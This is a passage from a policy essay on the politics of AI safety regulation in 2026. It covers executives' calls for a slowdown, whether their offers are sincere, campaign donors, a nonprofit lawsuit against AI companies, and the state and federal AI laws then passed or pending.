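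Politicians weren't in a hurry either. Speaker Mike Johnson talked of a "partnership" with AI companies, and Trump resisted a slowdown. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings running into "political intransigence" in Washington. Four of the most powerful men in the industry, asking together, couldn't get Congress to act that month. That is discouraging for campaigners who expect a great deal from an executive's change of heart.

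### Why the offer was hard to accept

Recent events explain the timing of the September statements better than personalized blame does. Coxon's resignation came immediately before the essay, and the letter to the Senate describes several whistleblowers' accounts and a summer of incidents involving AI models. Those incidents would have worried the executives even if nobody had criticized them by name. Supporters of personalized blame could still claim the statements as a success, because they followed years of angry publicity and came close to what the protesters outside Anthropic had demanded in March.

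Blame also explains some executives' positions more plausibly than others'. Amodei had argued for safety rules for years, and Anthropic had endorsed a California safety law in 2025, so his essay was a stronger version of what he already thought. Altman's company had fought such laws, and he had admitted in April that he had underestimated the power of narratives about him. Public anger may well have helped change his position, though he has never said so.

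Suppose that it did. The campaigners then have a problem, because an executive who makes an offer under pressure may not mean it. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Campaigners start out thinking that an executive is as likely to be sincere as not. If nobody puts pressure on him, a sincere executive offers to slow down 80 percent of the time and an insincere one 10 percent. When an offer comes, the chance that he is sincere is:

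0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

After a year of hostile publicity, both kinds of executive have a reason to make the offer. A sincere one now makes it 90 percent of the time and an insincere one 70 percent. The chance that he is sincere is then:

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.56

Pressure has made an offer much more likely but much less informative. Campaigners started at 50 percent and have barely learned anything from the offer. The devil shift makes this worse, because people who have spent a year attacking Altman will probably start with a lower figure than he deserves.

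Campaigners can avoid relying on an executive's sincerity by asking for things he can't easily take back. A company can end inspections it agreed to voluntarily, but not an audit required by law. In the letter to the Senate, the signatories described the companies' voluntary commitments as "a step forward" and then asked for binding standards set by the government. They accepted the concession without relying on the people who made it. Matthew Myers had reached a similar arrangement with Philip Morris over the 2009 tobacco law.

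Offers are also more credible when a company gives something up to make them. OpenAI said it would hold off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. That commitment is more persuasive than a social media post, although companies also delay share sales for ordinary financial reasons. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the main donors to Leading the Future, the network that campaigns against candidates who favor state AI rules. His donations are his own, but a campaigner could reasonably ask which of OpenAI's leaders to believe.

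An executive who supports an audit and then hears exactly the same insults has little reason to support the next one. Still, the events of 2026 suggest that personal blame doesn't always prevent cooperation. In June, Altman reportedly met for an hour with Bernie Sanders, who had put him on his list of oligarchs. Musk and Altman, who fought each other in court in the spring, agreed in September about slowing down.

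OpenAI and Anthropic were also insulting each other. In April Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and elite control. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, complained that such caricatures encouraged tribalism when companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety. Five months later Altman praised Amodei's plan, which shows that an executive can work with someone who has insulted him if he has another reason to. But agreeing in public is easy, so the praise doesn't show that either company would honor a binding deal with the other.

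### Donors, candidates and a lawsuit

While the executives were asking for rules, industry donors were trying to defeat politicians who had written them. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts with immigration authorities. The donors evidently thought that personal blame worked, at least against a politician, and that immigration would move Democratic voters more than AI would.

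Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Platformer noted in April that, according to the company, its donations couldn't be used to influence federal elections. So a blamed company was funding part of the campaign for regulation. People who distrust all AI executives will see this as the company capturing the safety movement, while people who want a law may see it as the only way to compete with Leading the Future.

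Guardrails Action's threat to oppose candidates, which Gold reported on 7 October, avoided the main weakness of blaming Altman because it was aimed at people who can vote for a law. But progressive groups can do little to frighten a Republican in a safe seat. Democrats in safe seats didn't have much to fear in 2026 either, because the warning came less than a month before the election, after every primary was over.

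The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that AI was rarely the headline issue. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, and she thinks investors were reacting to the new Congress. A fall in share prices can show what investors expect, but not what voters wanted. Nobody can fairly claim the election result as a verdict on Altman or on personalized blame.

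The nonprofits then sued five AI companies, including Anthropic and Meta, on 12 November. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, which shares its name with Alex McCoy's group. The announcement's headline names the companies but no executives.

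Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI had also signed the September letter. Within two months, they had welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments as a step forward and then sued the same companies. Groups can consistently do both. The attorneys general who negotiated with tobacco companies in 1997 were suing them at the time, and the companies negotiated because of the lawsuits.

The AI plaintiffs have a weaker position because they are mostly trying to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened, and a judge may want to know what harm they have suffered. The lawsuit also treats Anthropic, which had offered the most in September, the same way as Meta. If the companies conclude that concessions won't protect them from lawsuits, they may offer fewer. Campaigners can reply that a company shouldn't be able to avoid a lawsuit by making a promise, especially one it can withdraw.

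### What has become law

The laws passed by early December were all state laws, and campaigns against executives had little to do with the first two. The table below omits state rules on chatbots and children.

| Measure | Main provisions | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Law since September 2025 |
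| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI safety law | Outside safety audits | Passed in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Annual audits, power to suspend a model, preemption of state safety laws | House bill, not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Power for Homeland Security to order a shutdown | House bill, not passed |
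| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care, power to block a model's release, preemption of state AI laws | Not passed |

SB 53 is a weaker successor to SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI opposed it, Musk supported it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Senator Scott Wiener came back the next year with SB 53, which dropped those two requirements. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it.

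OpenAI behaved differently. Platformer describes how OpenAI sent a sheriff's deputy with a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, an advocate for SB 53 at the nonprofit Encode, as part of an inquiry into whether Musk was directing or influencing the company's critics. Encode is the youth organization that Leicht admires. In September 2026 it signed the letter asking the Senate for mandatory independent audits, days after OpenAI had endorsed the audits in the FRONTIER Act. Calvin had better reasons than most to resent OpenAI, but his organization still ended up supporting some of the same provisions.

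New York's law has a similar history. Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes passed the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the final version. AI companies can therefore be partners on safety laws, but their support tends to come as the laws get weaker. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require companies to disclose information, whereas the Illinois law requires outside checks.

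Musk's record is the most confusing. He supported SB 1047 and endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 to overturn its law against algorithmic discrimination. Campaigners could reasonably blame him for the lawsuit and quote him on the need for a slowdown, as Sanders does, provided they explain the contradiction.

A federal law overriding state AI laws could undo much of this. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress can pass a law that overrides them. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a bill being drafted in September by Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. It would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic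 risks and let the government block an unsafe model, subject to appeal in federal court. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

The negotiators were still arguing about who would test the models. Klobuchar said that any agreement had to make developers work with government experts. The signatories of the September letter shared this concern and also wanted to keep the state laws. A power to block models would go beyond anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so accepting some preemption in return wouldn't be absurd. But if developers ran the tests, the government would have to rely on evidence from the companies it was supposed to control when deciding whether to block a model.

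Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, and Smith still treated a federal standard as something the next Congress might produce. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse. Thune will then lose control of the Senate's agenda and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee, which should make it harder to pass a law that preempts the states and leaves testing to the companies. To enact a bill, Democrats will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
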